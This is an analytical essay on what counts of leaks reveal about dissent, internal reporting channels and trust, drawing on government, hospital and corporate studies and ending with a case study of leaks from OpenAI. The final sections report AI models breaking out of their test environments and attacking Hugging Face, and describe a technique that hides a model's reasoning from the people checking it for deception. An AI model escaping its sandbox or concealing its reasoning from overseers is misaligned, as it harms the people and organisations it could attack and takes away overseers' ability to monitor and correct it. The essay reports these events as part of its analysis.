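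One way to test the two accounts is to see whether prosecutions rise when leakers become easier to catch. Government computers now log who opens or prints a file, which should lead to more prosecutions if the difficulty of catching leakers was the main obstacle. Pozen predicted that enforcement would stay low despite new technology. *Restoring the Balance Between Secrecy and Transparency* (Wells, 2017) counts three Espionage Act prosecutions over press leaks before Barack Obama took office, and at least nine under Obama and Donald Trump by October 2017. This clear rise favours Sagar's account, though about one case a year is still very few for a government that leaks daily.

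Wells also finds that most of the defendants were low- or mid-level employees who wanted to expose something about a government programme. This is only limited evidence for one account over the other, because under either account, leaders would spare themselves and their allies.

Better evidence would come from cases in which leaders knew who had leaked, the leak had hurt them, and they could have punished the person quietly. Pozen's view would gain support if leaders usually did nothing in such cases, and Sagar's if they usually punished the leaker. Most of the relevant personnel files are closed. The lack of recorded penalties at the four agencies gives Pozen some support, but those agencies may not have known who their leakers were.

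### The trouble with counting

The best yearly figures on US leaks are counts of referrals, in which an agency reports a suspected criminal leak to the Justice Department. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, obtained the numbers for 2009 to 2015. The 2016 figure comes from Euronews (2019), the 2017 and 2018 figures from a Justice Department letter (2019), and the last two from The Intercept's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* (2021).

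| Year | Referrals | Year | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 44 | 2015 | 18 |
| 2010 | 33 | 2016 | 37 |
| 2011 | 41 | 2017 | 120 |
| 2012 | 46 | 2018 | 88 |
| 2013 | 55 | 2019 | 71 |
| 2014 | 41 | 2020, to September | 55 |

Leak referrals more than tripled in Trump's first year, but prosecutions did not keep pace. From 2009 to 2013, agencies made 219 referrals, and Pozen counts eight criminal cases against media leakers in about the same period, or one for every 27 referrals. From 2017 to September 2020, agencies made 334 referrals, and The Intercept names four people the Trump administration prosecuted, or one for every 84. The comparison is rough because cases take years and the list of four may be incomplete. Still, measuring leaks by referrals would suggest a sharp increase, while measuring them by prosecutions would suggest none.

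Neither number measures leaking itself. The number of referrals depends on three things:

referrals = leaks × share that agencies notice × share of those that they report

The Federation of American Scientists treated its figures as a rough guide to how many separate leaks there were. That is reasonable only if the two shares stay about the same from year to year, and in 2017 at least one of them changed. The CIA, under its new director Mike Pompeo, sent 75 of that year's 120 referrals. Over the previous ten years, it had made 93% of its referrals in the same year it opened a file on the leak, but in 2017 it did so for 41%. About 44 of the 75 therefore came from files opened in earlier years, mostly under Obama. Without them, the 2017 total would have been about 76, which is still twice the 2016 figure, so the older files account for roughly half of the increase.

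The other half is harder to explain. Steven Aftergood, who ran the Federation's work on secrecy, thought in 2019 that the surge probably reflected a large increase in actual leaks, according to Euronews. Two years later he told The Intercept that constant complaints from Trump and other senior officials might have encouraged agencies to report leaks they would once have ignored. David Laufman, who had supervised leak investigations at the Justice Department, recalled that a higher share of referrals were weak and came from agencies that wanted to show they were "on the team". More leaking and more reporting may both have contributed, but the totals don't show how much of the surge came from each.

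Agencies normally report so few leaks that a small change in reporting can have a large effect on the number of referrals. A Senate study in the 1970s found that agencies had referred three of thirty recent leaks. If that share rose from a tenth to a fifth, referrals would double even if the number of leaks stayed the same. Reporting also varies between agencies. The CIA made more than 64% of the referrals in The Intercept's records and the NSA another 15%, while the Drug Enforcement Administration made only one from 2007 to 2019.

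The figures also don't reflect the size of a leak. The NSA made two referrals on the day The Guardian published its first story from Snowden's files, and they count the same in a yearly total as two referrals for minor leaks about a budget.

AI labs publish no comparable series, so outsiders usually count news stories. This avoids the problem of what an agency chooses to report, but the count depends on how many reporters cover the lab and what their editors find interesting. If a lab announces that it has dismissed three leakers, that number, like a referral count, reflects both how hard the lab looked and how much its staff leaked.

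### From a government to a lab

Pozen thought some of his arguments might apply to other institutions, but he did not test them on companies. His arguments about who leaks probably apply best to AI labs. A lab's executives know reporters, have information worth printing, and sound authoritative, much like a president's appointees. They can also plant stories, as OpenAI could have done with the memo it gave NPR. Researchers, product managers and safety staff compete for computing power and argue over launch dates, so leaks and counter-leaks among them are likely too.

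His explanation for why leaders tolerate leaks fits a lab less well. Much of it depends on the classification system, which covers so much of foreign policy that a president can hardly explain a decision without revealing something secret. Official declassification is slow, and an anonymous briefing gets around it. A lab's chief executive can explain a decision in a blog post the same day. He needs plants mainly for things he might want to deny, such as a merger that may fall through, so he has less need for real leaks to disguise the plants.

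Labs also punish leakers differently than the government does. An official who leaks classified information risks prison, but the risk is tiny. An engineer who leaks a product plan would normally face dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit, which is milder but much easier to impose. She also lacks the legal protection that Kaufman and Sanjour had, because American companies can generally dismiss people without proving misconduct. If prison were five times as bad as dismissal, but the official had a 0.3% chance of prison and the engineer a 10% chance of dismissal, the engineer's expected penalty would be nearly seven times the official's, so the milder punishment would deter more. This calculation leaves out the informal penalties that Pozen describes, which would narrow the gap.

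Labs could help settle the argument between Pozen and Sagar. Many of the obstacles that Sagar describes are weaker at a company, which can dismiss someone without a jury and without answering to Congress. If labs don't punish even known leakers, the most likely reason would be that their leaders find leaks useful. However, labs still cannot easily force a reporter to name a source, and searching for leakers may upset staff they badly want to keep.

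Elections regularly put new political appointees in charge of permanent staff who may dislike their plans, and Pozen sees leaks as one way those staff fight back. Elections also give leakers an audience that can remove the people in charge. A lab has no scheduled change of leadership, and its customers and investors may not care about what worries its researchers. A president who lets leaks happen may win the trust of voters and Congress, but a lab's chief executive has less to gain from doing so, unless regulators or recruits value openness enough to reward it.

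Washington also has an established group of reporters who deal with the same officials for years and sometimes delay a story or leave out details when the government objects. AI labs are newer and have no equally settled arrangement with the press. A disgruntled engineer can talk to a national newspaper or a specialist newsletter, or post anonymously on social media. Readers therefore have less evidence about who is behind a disclosure and whether anyone has checked it.

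Equity is one of two influences on lab employees that have no real counterpart in government. If an engineer holds shares worth $2 million and a damaging leak cuts the company's value by 1%, she loses $20,000 even if nobody learns she was the source. A flattering leak could make her money. Equity should therefore shift the mix of leaks towards good news, which makes it harder to tell a leak from a plant.

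The other difference between AI labs and governments is competition for staff. A national security official who loses her clearance may have to leave the field, whereas a dismissed AI researcher might have another offer within a week. Having other job options makes leaking less frightening, though rivals may hesitate to hire a known leaker. It also makes resigning easier, which weakens voice in Hirschman's theory. Nobody can predict from theory alone whether labs will leak more or less than governments.

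### A count that includes the leaders

Suppose reporters publish 20 anonymous disclosures from a lab in one year, 12 from executives and 8 from staff who object to something. The next year the executives have less to promote and leak 4 times, while the staff leak 16 times. The total is still 20, although leaks by objecting staff have doubled. If the executives had instead leaked 24 times and the staff 8, the total would have risen to 32 with no change in leaks by objecting staff.

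An outsider has to sort leaks before counting them, and research on leaks in Washington offers some help. Sagar's question about whose interests a disclosure serves is a good start, though a faction may benefit from a story that a rival planted clumsily. It also matters whether the source handed over documents or only talked, and how many people could have known the information. Two reporters could easily disagree about a particular case. If nobody has sorted a lab's leaks, the total number published is at most an upper limit on the number that came from unhappy staff.

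## Do frequent leaks point to dissent, weak internal channels or low trust?

Even after an outsider has excluded planted stories and leaks from executives' quarrels as well as she can, a lab's staff may still seem to leak to reporters every month. She will probably hear one of three explanations: the staff object to what the lab is doing, they have no working way to object internally, or they don't trust the people who would hear their objections. A board that wanted fewer leaks would need a different remedy in each case.

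### Three explanations

Dissent means that an unusually large share of staff object to the lab's decisions, or that those who object feel unusually strongly. The lab may have heard their objections in full and decided against them. Leaks caused by dissent would become less frequent if the lab changed those decisions.

Internal channels are weak if complaints never reach anyone who can act on them or never get an answer. Staff at such a lab may have no more complaints than staff elsewhere. Leaks caused by weak channels would fall if complaints started getting answers, even if many of the answers were no.

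Trust can be low even when internal channels work well, because it depends on what staff believe. A lab may have an excellent reporting line, with an independent director who reads the messages every morning, but staff won't use it if they suspect that the messages reach the chief executive. Opening a second line would not help much, because they would suspect that one too.

Weak channels and low trust are easy to confuse. *Employee Silence Is Not Always Consent* (Bogosian and Stefanchin, 2018) draws on a survey of 400 managers and describes employees who keep quiet because they fear punishment, resent a boss who has let them down, or think speaking up is futile. Fear and resentment show low trust. A sense of futility could mean that the channel doesn't work, or that employees wrongly believe it doesn't. The article adds that when managers don't intend to act on feedback, employees take their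 dissent to other audiences, including social media, whether or not those audiences can do anything about it.

All three explanations can produce the same amount of leaking, as the invented figures in the table show. In each row, an employee's chance of leaking in a given year is the product of the three shares before it.

| Explanation | Share of staff who object | Share of objectors left unsatisfied | Share of those who leak | Yearly chance of leaking |
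|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent | 40% | 25%, who got a hearing and lost | 10% | 1% |
| Weak channels | 12.5% | 80%, who got no answer | 10% | 1% |
| Low trust | 12.5% | 80%, who never asked | 10% | 1% |

The lab with strong dissent has more than three times as many objectors as the other two, but its staff leak no more often. The last two rows differ only in what the leakers did before they called a reporter.

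### From willingness to headlines

An outsider does not observe even that 1%. She sees published stories, and their number also depends on things that have nothing to do with how staff feel:

published leaks per year = staff × share with access × yearly chance that such a person leaks × chance of publication

"Access" means having information that a reporter would want. The last term is the chance that a reporter believes the source, finds the information interesting and gets an editor to approve the story.

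Two hypothetical labs have staff who are equally willing to leak, at a rate of 1% a year. Lab A has 4,000 employees, half of whom have access, and reporters publish half of the leaks they receive. Lab B has 1,000 employees and is more open with them, so 90% have access, but few reporters cover it and only a tenth of its leaks are published.

Lab A: 4,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 10 leaks a year

Lab B: 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.9 leaks a year

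Lab A leaks eleven times as much as Lab B, although its employees are no more dissatisfied. A reader of the news would probably conclude that something was badly wrong at Lab A.

Adjusting for headcount removes only part of the difference between the labs. Lab A's leak rate, meaning published leaks per employee per year, is 0.25%, and Lab B's is 0.09%, so the gap shrinks from elevenfold to just under threefold. The rest comes from access and press attention, which outsiders can hardly measure because labs do not publish how many people can open a given document, and nobody outside a newsroom knows how many tips its reporters rejected.

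An outsider could try to estimate employees' willingness to leak from Lab A's ten leaks. If she knew only that between 30% and 90% of employees had access and that reporters published between 10% and 50% of what they heard, her estimate could fall anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.3%, a fifteenfold range.

Leak counts also vary by chance. If leaks happen independently of one another, a lab that averages ten a year will have fourteen or more in about one year out of seven, even if nothing at the lab has changed. Real counts vary more than that because one source may feed a reporter for months. At the Environmental Protection Agency under Reagan, leaks from three people made a staff of thousands look rebellious.

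The terms of the equation can also affect one another. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model in which a manager discovers a defect and must decide whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it outside. Moderate whistleblowing rewards work as intended, but very large ones can reduce reporting because of what managers and workers tell each other. People who leak to the press earn no such reward, but a manager who expects a leak has a similar reason to tell fewer people. Suppose Lab A's staff became twice as willing to leak and its managers responded by halving access. The lab would still have 4,000 × 0.25 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 leaks a year, and the outsider would see no change.

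### Rival explanations

Several explanations for frequent leaks other than dissent, weak channels and low trust correspond to terms in the equation. A lab that doubles its staff should expect twice as many leaks if nothing else changes. Giving everyone access to a document that only one team used to see has a similar effect. Google's Dragonfly project, which few employees knew about, stayed out of the press at first.

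More reporters covering AI labs can increase the number of published leaks in two ways. They publish tips that would once have been ignored, and they seek out sources. An engineer who would never have contacted a newspaper may answer a friendly message from a journalist who already knows part of the story. This outreach raises the yearly chance that an employee leaks, so even a perfect estimate of that chance would not measure discontent alone.

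Leaks during a hiring war, when labs compete for the same researchers with very large offers, are harder to interpret because good outside offers encourage both leaking and leaving. The offers also become news. The candidate, her current employer, the recruiter and the rival lab all know the amount, so a story about pay at one lab may well come from somebody at another.

When a lab's leaders split into factions, a few people can produce many leaks. The equation multiplies an average chance by the number of staff with access, so it doesn't show when a few people leak far more than the rest, such as a vice-president who talks to a reporter every week. If five executives at Lab A each leaked four times a year and reporters published half of those leaks, that alone would double the lab's total.

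The equation excludes planted stories because they are not leaks. If the outsider doesn't recognise them, she will count them as leaks. A lab that plants more stories before raising money will then appear to have a growing problem with its staff.

### What each explanation predicts

Leaks should differ in content, timing and source depending on whether the main cause is dissent, weak internal channels or low trust. The table gives the pattern to expect for each.

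| Main cause | Content | Timing | Leaker's rank | Raised inside first? | After a channel improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent | The disputed decision, often about safety or customers | Around the decision, especially before a launch | Staff who work on the disputed matter | Usually, and the answer was no | Little change while the decision stands |
| Weak channels | Specific problems that somebody could fix, including pay and workload | After weeks or months without an answer | Junior and middle ranks, far from the executives | Yes, without a reply, or there was nowhere to raise it | Leaks fall and internal reports rise |
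| Low trust | Leaders' conduct, broken promises, gaps between public and private statements | After a broken promise or a dismissal that seems unfair | Any rank, including people who could speak to the chief executive | Often not, although a channel exists | Little change until colleagues use it safely |
| More staff, access or reporters | The usual mix, with plenty of product news | Follows hiring, new access or new coverage | The usual mix | No particular pattern | Little change |
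| Hiring war | Pay offers, departures, research plans | During recruiting drives | Sought-after researchers, recruiters, rivals' staff | Usually nothing to raise | Little change |
| Factions at the top | Personalities and rivals' plans | Before reorganisations and board meetings | Executives and their aides | Yes, among the executives | Little change, since they already have a hearing |
| Plants | Flattering product news, ideas under test | When it suits the lab | Executives and press staff | Does not apply | Little change |

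Leaks about products and personalities are therefore weak evidence for any of the three main explanations. Leaks about pay are ambiguous, because a salary list might come from an underpaid engineer whom HR has ignored or from a recruiter who wants to show what his lab can offer.

Safety leaks make a pure hiring war or a series of planted stories less likely, but they don't show whether the cause is dissent, weak internal channels or low trust. Suppose a newspaper prints a lab's internal safety assessment a week before a launch. The source may have argued against the launch and lost, written to a committee that never replied, or kept quiet at work because the last person who objected was moved to another team. The leak would look the same in all three cases, and it could also have come from an executive who wants to delay a rival's product.

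The table's most useful column, on what happened inside the lab before the leak, is also the hardest for an outsider to fill in. Reporters sometimes say that a source had raised the matter with managers, but they have less reason to mention it when she hadn't. Details of who said what in which meeting could also identify her. If the source hands over emails, those are better evidence.

Suppose an outsider initially thinks dissent, weak channels and low trust are equally likely to be behind a lab's leaks. Learning that the lab had ten leaks doesn't change her estimate, because each of the three could produce ten just as easily. She then finds that one leak includes emails in which an engineer reports the same fault three times and gets no reply. She judges that such emails would appear in 60% of leak records caused by weak channels, 20% of those caused by dissent and 10% of those caused by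 low trust, since distrustful people seldom write such emails. The probability of weak channels is now 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%, while dissent falls to 22% and low trust to 11%. The emails are therefore more informative than the number of leaks, although a cautious reader would allow for the leaker having chosen which emails to share.

The last column describes something close to an experiment. If a lab opens a good reporting line and leaks fall while internal reports rise, weak channels were probably a major cause of the leaks. If leaks continue, dissent, low trust and most of the rival explanations remain possible.

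In practice, the experiment rarely isolates one cause. Labs tend to improve their channels after an embarrassing year, which is often partly bad luck. If Lab A opened a hotline after a year with sixteen leaks, the count would probably fall back towards its average of ten even if nobody used the hotline. Labs may also change several things at once. When William Ruckelshaus took over the Environmental Protection Agency, the staff got open argument and a more trusted leader at the same time, so nobody can tell which mattered more. The two employees who kept leaking under him fit the table's prediction for people who object to the policy itself.

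Better channels may also reduce leaks that come from dissent, which makes the causes in the table even harder to tell apart. Bashshur and Oc describe an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley in which some people could give their views only after the decision, when it was too late to affect it. They still judged the process fairer than people who had no say did. A researcher who loses an argument may be less inclined to call a reporter if they got a proper hearing.

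The causes also lead to one another over time. Hunton, Price and Hall, in another study that Bashshur and Oc review, found that people whose views were ignored produced 41% less than people whose views led to action. The study measured output rather than trust, but the result suggests that ignoring a complaint can quickly damage a working relationship. If a lab's committee is slow to handle complaints, staff could stop believing the lab's promises and then oppose decisions they would once have accepted. All three explanations may be true by the time reporters notice the leaks.

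### Better wards, more errors

Frequent leaks could also be a good sign. Research on complaints and reports inside organisations has found that, in some places, more reports were associated with better management.

The best-known case comes from hospitals. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations behave, joined a research project on drug errors and expected well-run wards to make fewer. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 paper of the same name. Researchers chose eight units at random from two city teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators checked charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential written reports. They counted drug errors that had harmed a patient and those that could have. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, 55% of those asked, filled in a questionnaire about their unit and its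 leadership.

The rate of detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days and was higher in units that their own staff rated more highly. It had a correlation of 0.74 with both the quality of the nurse manager's coaching and the quality of relationships in the unit, where 1 would mean that the rankings matched exactly.

Edmondson proposed that the number of detected errors depends on both how many errors staff make and how willing they are to report them, so she did not conclude that good managers cause mistakes. She also suggested that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the questionnaires, then observed and interviewed staff in each of the eight units and ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely followed the error rates, except for one unit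 that was clearly out of place.

The strongest evidence for her reading is how the errors came to light. Errors that investigators knew of only because somebody volunteered them had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching. For errors that also appeared in the charts, where willingness to report matters less, the correlation was 0.31 and could easily have been chance. If well-coached teams had made more mistakes, the charts should have shown it more clearly.

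Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that a nurse in a punitive unit who had made a mistake felt treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad", while a member of staff in an open unit trusted colleagues not to make her feel worse than she already did. Both units were in the same hospital, and Edmondson attributed such differences more to small groups and their managers than to the culture of the whole organisation. An AI lab could likewise have one team that argues freely and another that is afraid to, and a company-wide leak count would not show the difference.

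The study covered only eight units, so the 0.55 correlation between a direct measure of willingness to report errors and error rates could be due to chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors they revealed, so open units may have made fewer mistakes than the others, as many, or more.

Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, used far more data, drawn from safety incident reports at 148 English hospital trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals. In 2011 the typical trust filed about six reports for every hundred admissions. Trusts that reported more incidents had similar death rates to the others, after adjusting for how ill their patients were, and patients rated their care about the same.

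The staff survey was more informative. Reporting was somewhat more common where staff said the trust encouraged it (a correlation of 0.26) and somewhat less common where staff said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). There was no detectable link between reporting and whether staff had recently seen an incident. These correlations are weak, but they suggest that the number of reports reflected how a trust treated reporting at least as much as how many incidents it had.

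Howell and colleagues therefore advise against judging a hospital's safety by its reporting rate. This supports the more cautious half of Edmondson's result, but they do not find that hospitals with more reports are safer. The national system received about 67,000 reports from acute hospitals between 2003 and 2005, and more than a million in 2013 alone. Hospitals had become more used to the system, so the increase does not measure a change in their safety.

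### Busy hotlines and fewer lawsuits

Companies provide a closer comparison with AI labs. Professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained records of more than two million employee reports from over 1,000 listed US companies (*Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, 2020). The records came from NAVEX, a firm that runs hotlines and other systems through which employees can report problems to management, including theft, harassment, safety hazards and doubtful accounting. The researchers could see how much each company's staff used its system, but not names or the text of the complaints.

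If reports mainly reflect how much is going wrong, companies with many of them should later face more lawsuits. But if every company has problems and reports mainly reflect how many of them management hears about, those companies should face fewer lawsuits, because managers can act early.

The evidence supports the second prediction better. Stubben and Welch described an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 companies, in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). The post gives the size of the effect for a one-standard-deviation increase in use, roughly the difference between an average company and a clearly active one.

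| Outcome | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Significant pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total paid in settlements | 8.9% less | 20.4% less |

That means about four fewer lawsuits in the next year for a company that would otherwise face 100. The effect is modest, but many managers would expect the opposite. By 2020 the researchers had added that companies with more reports also paid fewer fines.

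This does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. The active companies were also older, more profitable and better governed, and a well-run company might attract reports and avoid court for reasons that have little to do with its hotline. NAVEX, which supplied the data, also sells hotline systems. But the result makes it hard to treat a large number of internal reports as a sign of trouble. It also shows that a small number can be misleading. Welch and Stubben mention managers who reduced reports by changing the hotline's phone number, ignoring complaints or retaliating against people who complained.

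### From reports to leaks

A count of leaks from an AI lab, like a count of drug errors in a hospital, depends on both how much is wrong and how willing people are to reveal it, and the count alone cannot separate the two. The hospital and hotline studies support this point, but they do not show that frequent leaks are a sign of a healthy lab whose staff feel free to speak, because trust affects reports and leaks differently.

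Nurses who trust their managers are more likely to tell them about mistakes. Engineers are likewise more likely to take a problem to a manager they trust, so they have less need to go to a reporter. Trust should therefore increase internal reports and reduce leaks.

Kaptein (2020), in *How Much You See Is How You Respond*, found that the more unethical behaviour employees saw around them, the more inclined they said they were to report it outside the company. This inclination rose steadily, while their inclination to report internally fell, steeply at first and then more gently. Saying one would report externally is much easier than doing it, and many leaks from labs concern disagreements rather than misconduct. Still, if leakers behave similarly, a drop in internal reports and a rise in leaks could both result from worsening conduct at the same company.

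Reports also let managers talk with the employee who raised the problem, which leaks usually don't. According to Welch and Stubben, 71.5% of the people who used the hotlines gave their names, and much of the benefit came from the conversation that followed. Some first reports contained hardly any detail because the employee wanted to see who would respond before saying more. When an anonymous source goes to a newspaper instead, a lab's managers learn about the problem at the same time as customers, regulators and rivals, and may spend the first week looking for the source.

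Studies of allegations that reach outsiders find a different pattern. *Whistle-Blowing* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, 2010) examined 218 cases between 1989 and 2004 in which employees accused US companies of financial misconduct. Some had appeared in the press, while others came from complaints to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration and received little publicity. On average, the company's shares fell 2.8% relative to the market in the five days around the news, and 7.3% if the employee alleged earnings manipulation. Companies accused in the press later had to correct their accounts more often, and faced more shareholder lawsuits, than similar companies that nobody had accused.

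Lawsuits became rarer after internal reports and more common after public allegations. Publicity probably explains part of the difference, since a newspaper story can prompt shareholders to sue. Another part may arise because employees take the worst cases to outsiders, or go to them only after managers have failed to act. The two kinds of report also aren't directly comparable, because a hotline receives complaints about broken thermostats as well as fraud.

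Bowen and colleagues' results also support some explanations other than discontent. The accused companies tended to be large, growing, successful and highly regarded, as leading AI labs are. Such companies have more people who might talk, and newspapers have more reason to print what they say. But allegations were also more common at companies that had cut staff or had worse governance, so size and fame do not fully explain them. Companies accused in the press later improved their governance, while those in the little-publicised OSHA cases did not. That fits the idea that leaking works as voice mainly by attracting public attention.

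Good internal channels may also reduce outside disclosures less than one would hope. Stubben and Welch found no link between how heavily employees used a company's internal reporting system and how many reports regulators received about the company. Reports to regulators differ from leaks to reporters, and they are rare enough that the data could miss a modest effect. Still, the finding counts against the claim that a heavily used hotline will end leaks.

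An outsider would learn much more from leaks and internal reports together than from either alone. Suppose two labs each have ten leaks in a year, but staff file 400 internal reports at one and four at the other. Leaks make up about 2% of all disclosures, internal and external, at the first lab and 71% at the second, which suggests that staff with concerns at the second lab have given up on internal channels. The comparison still needs care because many of the 400 reports may be about minor matters such as office temperature, and some of the leaks may be gossip.

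Welch said in Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right* that investors usually cannot get the internal figure from companies and that boards should ask for it. He said the reports would ideally be public, but he did not know whether that would ever happen.

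## What do the leaks from OpenAI show?

OpenAI does not publish how many concerns its staff raise internally, so outsiders have to judge the company largely by what reaches the press. Since late 2023, reporters have obtained OpenAI memos, details of the company's research, a departing economist's farewell message and an account of a phone call between two executives.

### Ten leaks from three years

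The table sorts ten of these leaks by content, likely source, whether anyone had first raised the matter inside the company, and who stood to gain. These are illustrative examples that all drew wide attention and were selected for variety, so the proportions in the table can't be generalised to OpenAI's leaks as a whole. Because the leakers are anonymous, the entries about sources and gains are judgements.

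| Date | What got out | Likely source | Raised inside first? | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | A research result called Q*, and a letter warning the board about it | Researchers, or someone close to the board | Reportedly, but another source denied it | Defenders of the board's attempt to remove Altman, and OpenAI's reputation |
| July 2024 | Safety tests squeezed into about a week before a launch | Safety staff | Unclear | Staff who wanted longer tests |
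| Dec 2025 | Altman's "code red" memo about ChatGPT | Any of the staff who received it | Nothing to raise | Rivals, and perhaps OpenAI |
| Dec 2025 | Limits on publishing economic research | Research staff | Yes | Researchers who wanted to publish |
| Feb 2026 | ChatGPT taking priority over long-term research | Current and former researchers | Probably | Researchers short of computing power |
| Apr 2026 | Memo about a reshuffle of executives | A recipient of any rank | Unclear | Nobody obvious |
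| 1 Sept 2026 | A technique behind the Astra model | Someone who knew how OpenAI built it | Unknown | Opponents of the technique, and rivals |
| 29 Sept 2026 | Security warnings that executives had brushed aside | The employees who gave the warnings | Yes | Staff who wanted tighter security |
| 3 Nov 2026 | Older warnings about access to code and tools | Five people familiar with the company | Yes | Staff who wanted tighter security |
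| Nov 2026 | How an executive learned that she was losing her job | An executive or an aide | Does not apply | Possibly one side in a dispute at the top |

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) offers the strongest evidence that OpenAI's internal channels are weak. It reports that two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They worried that the company could neither gauge how advanced the models were nor keep them secure. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other organisations.

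The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to Business Standard (2026), which ran the same article, the two employees, who were not authorised to speak publicly, said that no additional safeguards followed. The people who gave the warnings were therefore apparently among those who leaked them, which outsiders can seldom establish. The reporters also saw the messages, so the claim that staff raised their concerns internally first does not depend on anyone's memory.

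A longer Chinese account of the same reporting, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that staff had raised such worries for months. Some had asked whether OpenAI's software for managing everyday security had flaws. Two employees said the company either ignored these concerns or acted too slowly. Staff also said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved.

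OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He said the company was improving its practices, recognised that it needed to move faster, and had slowed some of its AI development. In 凤凰网's account, he did not dispute the two emails or the executives' answer.

The case only partly fits weak channels, despite the word "ignored" in the headline. The two employees reached people with the power to act, who answered that the schedule came first. The employees were heard, in a sense, and overruled, which is closer to dissent. The questions that went unanswered for months fit weak channels better. OpenAI may well have had both problems, but answering questions faster would have fixed only the weak channels, because the two employees wanted better monitoring even if it delayed a release.

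Outside researchers who gave their names had similar trouble getting a response. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, found a flaw that could expose all of a ChatGPT user's private conversations. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, said that the report stalled in OpenAI's official reward programme until he contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company, who responded promptly. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. Two months earlier Stuckey had written scornfully about how far the security firm Hacktron had gone to show that it could break in, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid the firm $6,500. Neither group worked for OpenAI, so this is only indirect evidence about its staff, but Wardle's experience suggests that knowing the right person worked better than the official route.

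Hindsight may make a failure to act on a warning look more typical than it was. Suppose staff send executives 200 warnings in a year and the executives act on 190 of them. If one of the other ten comes before a disaster, reporters will hear about that one and probably about none of the 190. The leak would show that executives failed to act on the warning that mattered most, but not that they usually fail to act.

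OpenAI had also begun to change before the story appeared. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on 16 September that the company was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models, and on 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns. The emails predate the new process, so their publication a day later did not test it. But OpenAI was still reviewing its practices, and publicity could influence what it did next. The leak is therefore a plausible case of voice, even though it came too late to prevent the attack.

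On 3 November Reuters reported more old warnings from OpenAI staff, citing five people familiar with the company. Staff had raised these concerns before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings*, 2026). The concerns were about access to code, research documentation and internal tools, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), and the company replied that it keeps sensitive systems protected. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a related complaint about foreign spies in a memo to the board, written after a break-in in 2023.

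If these accounts are right, staff raised similar worries for about four years, so it would be hard to blame them on one rushed release. But the November report may not be independent of the September one, because a prominent story gives former employees and reporters a reason to contact each other.

### Disputes over safety and research

The 2026 emails revived an older argument about release dates. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI denied cutting corners, and a spokeswoman, Taya Christianson, told The Verge that "rigorous debate is critical given the significance of this technology" (quoted in techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*). The leak came two months after the launch, so it could have affected only later tests. In both years staff objected that release dates were limiting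 testing, and a better reporting line would not have settled that disagreement.

The clearest example of dissent concerns economic research. In December 2025, Wired cited four people who said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left the company some months earlier, and in a parting message to colleagues he described a tension between doing rigorous analysis and serving as an advocacy arm for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. OpenAI told Wired it had expanded its economic research.

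Cunningham's message was an internal objection, sent as he was leaving. Somebody, not necessarily Cunningham, then gave a reporter both the message and Kwon's reply. The objection leaked even though it had reached a senior executive and received a reasoned answer. Weak internal channels cannot easily explain this leak, but a researcher who still disagreed after hearing Kwon's reasons would have had a motive to go to the press.

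In February 2026 the Financial Times published a similar complaint from ten current and former employees. They said OpenAI was putting ChatGPT ahead of long-term research and that senior people were leaving as a result. Researchers outside the main work on language models had reportedly asked for computing power and received too little or none, so leadership probably knew what they wanted. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected the account and said long-term research still took up most of the company's computing power.

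With ten sources, the story is unlikely to have come from one embittered person. But the ten include both current and former employees, and for the former employees, talking to a reporter was a protest after they had left. The researchers may also have been wrong about the company's interests. A lab with limited computing power has to disappoint some teams, and those teams will often think the decision was short-sighted.

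The Astra leak is harder to interpret. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique, called recurrent depth, that would make the model show less of its reasoning. AI models usually solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, which people can read to look for signs of deception. Recurrent depth lets a model do more of the work before it writes anything down.

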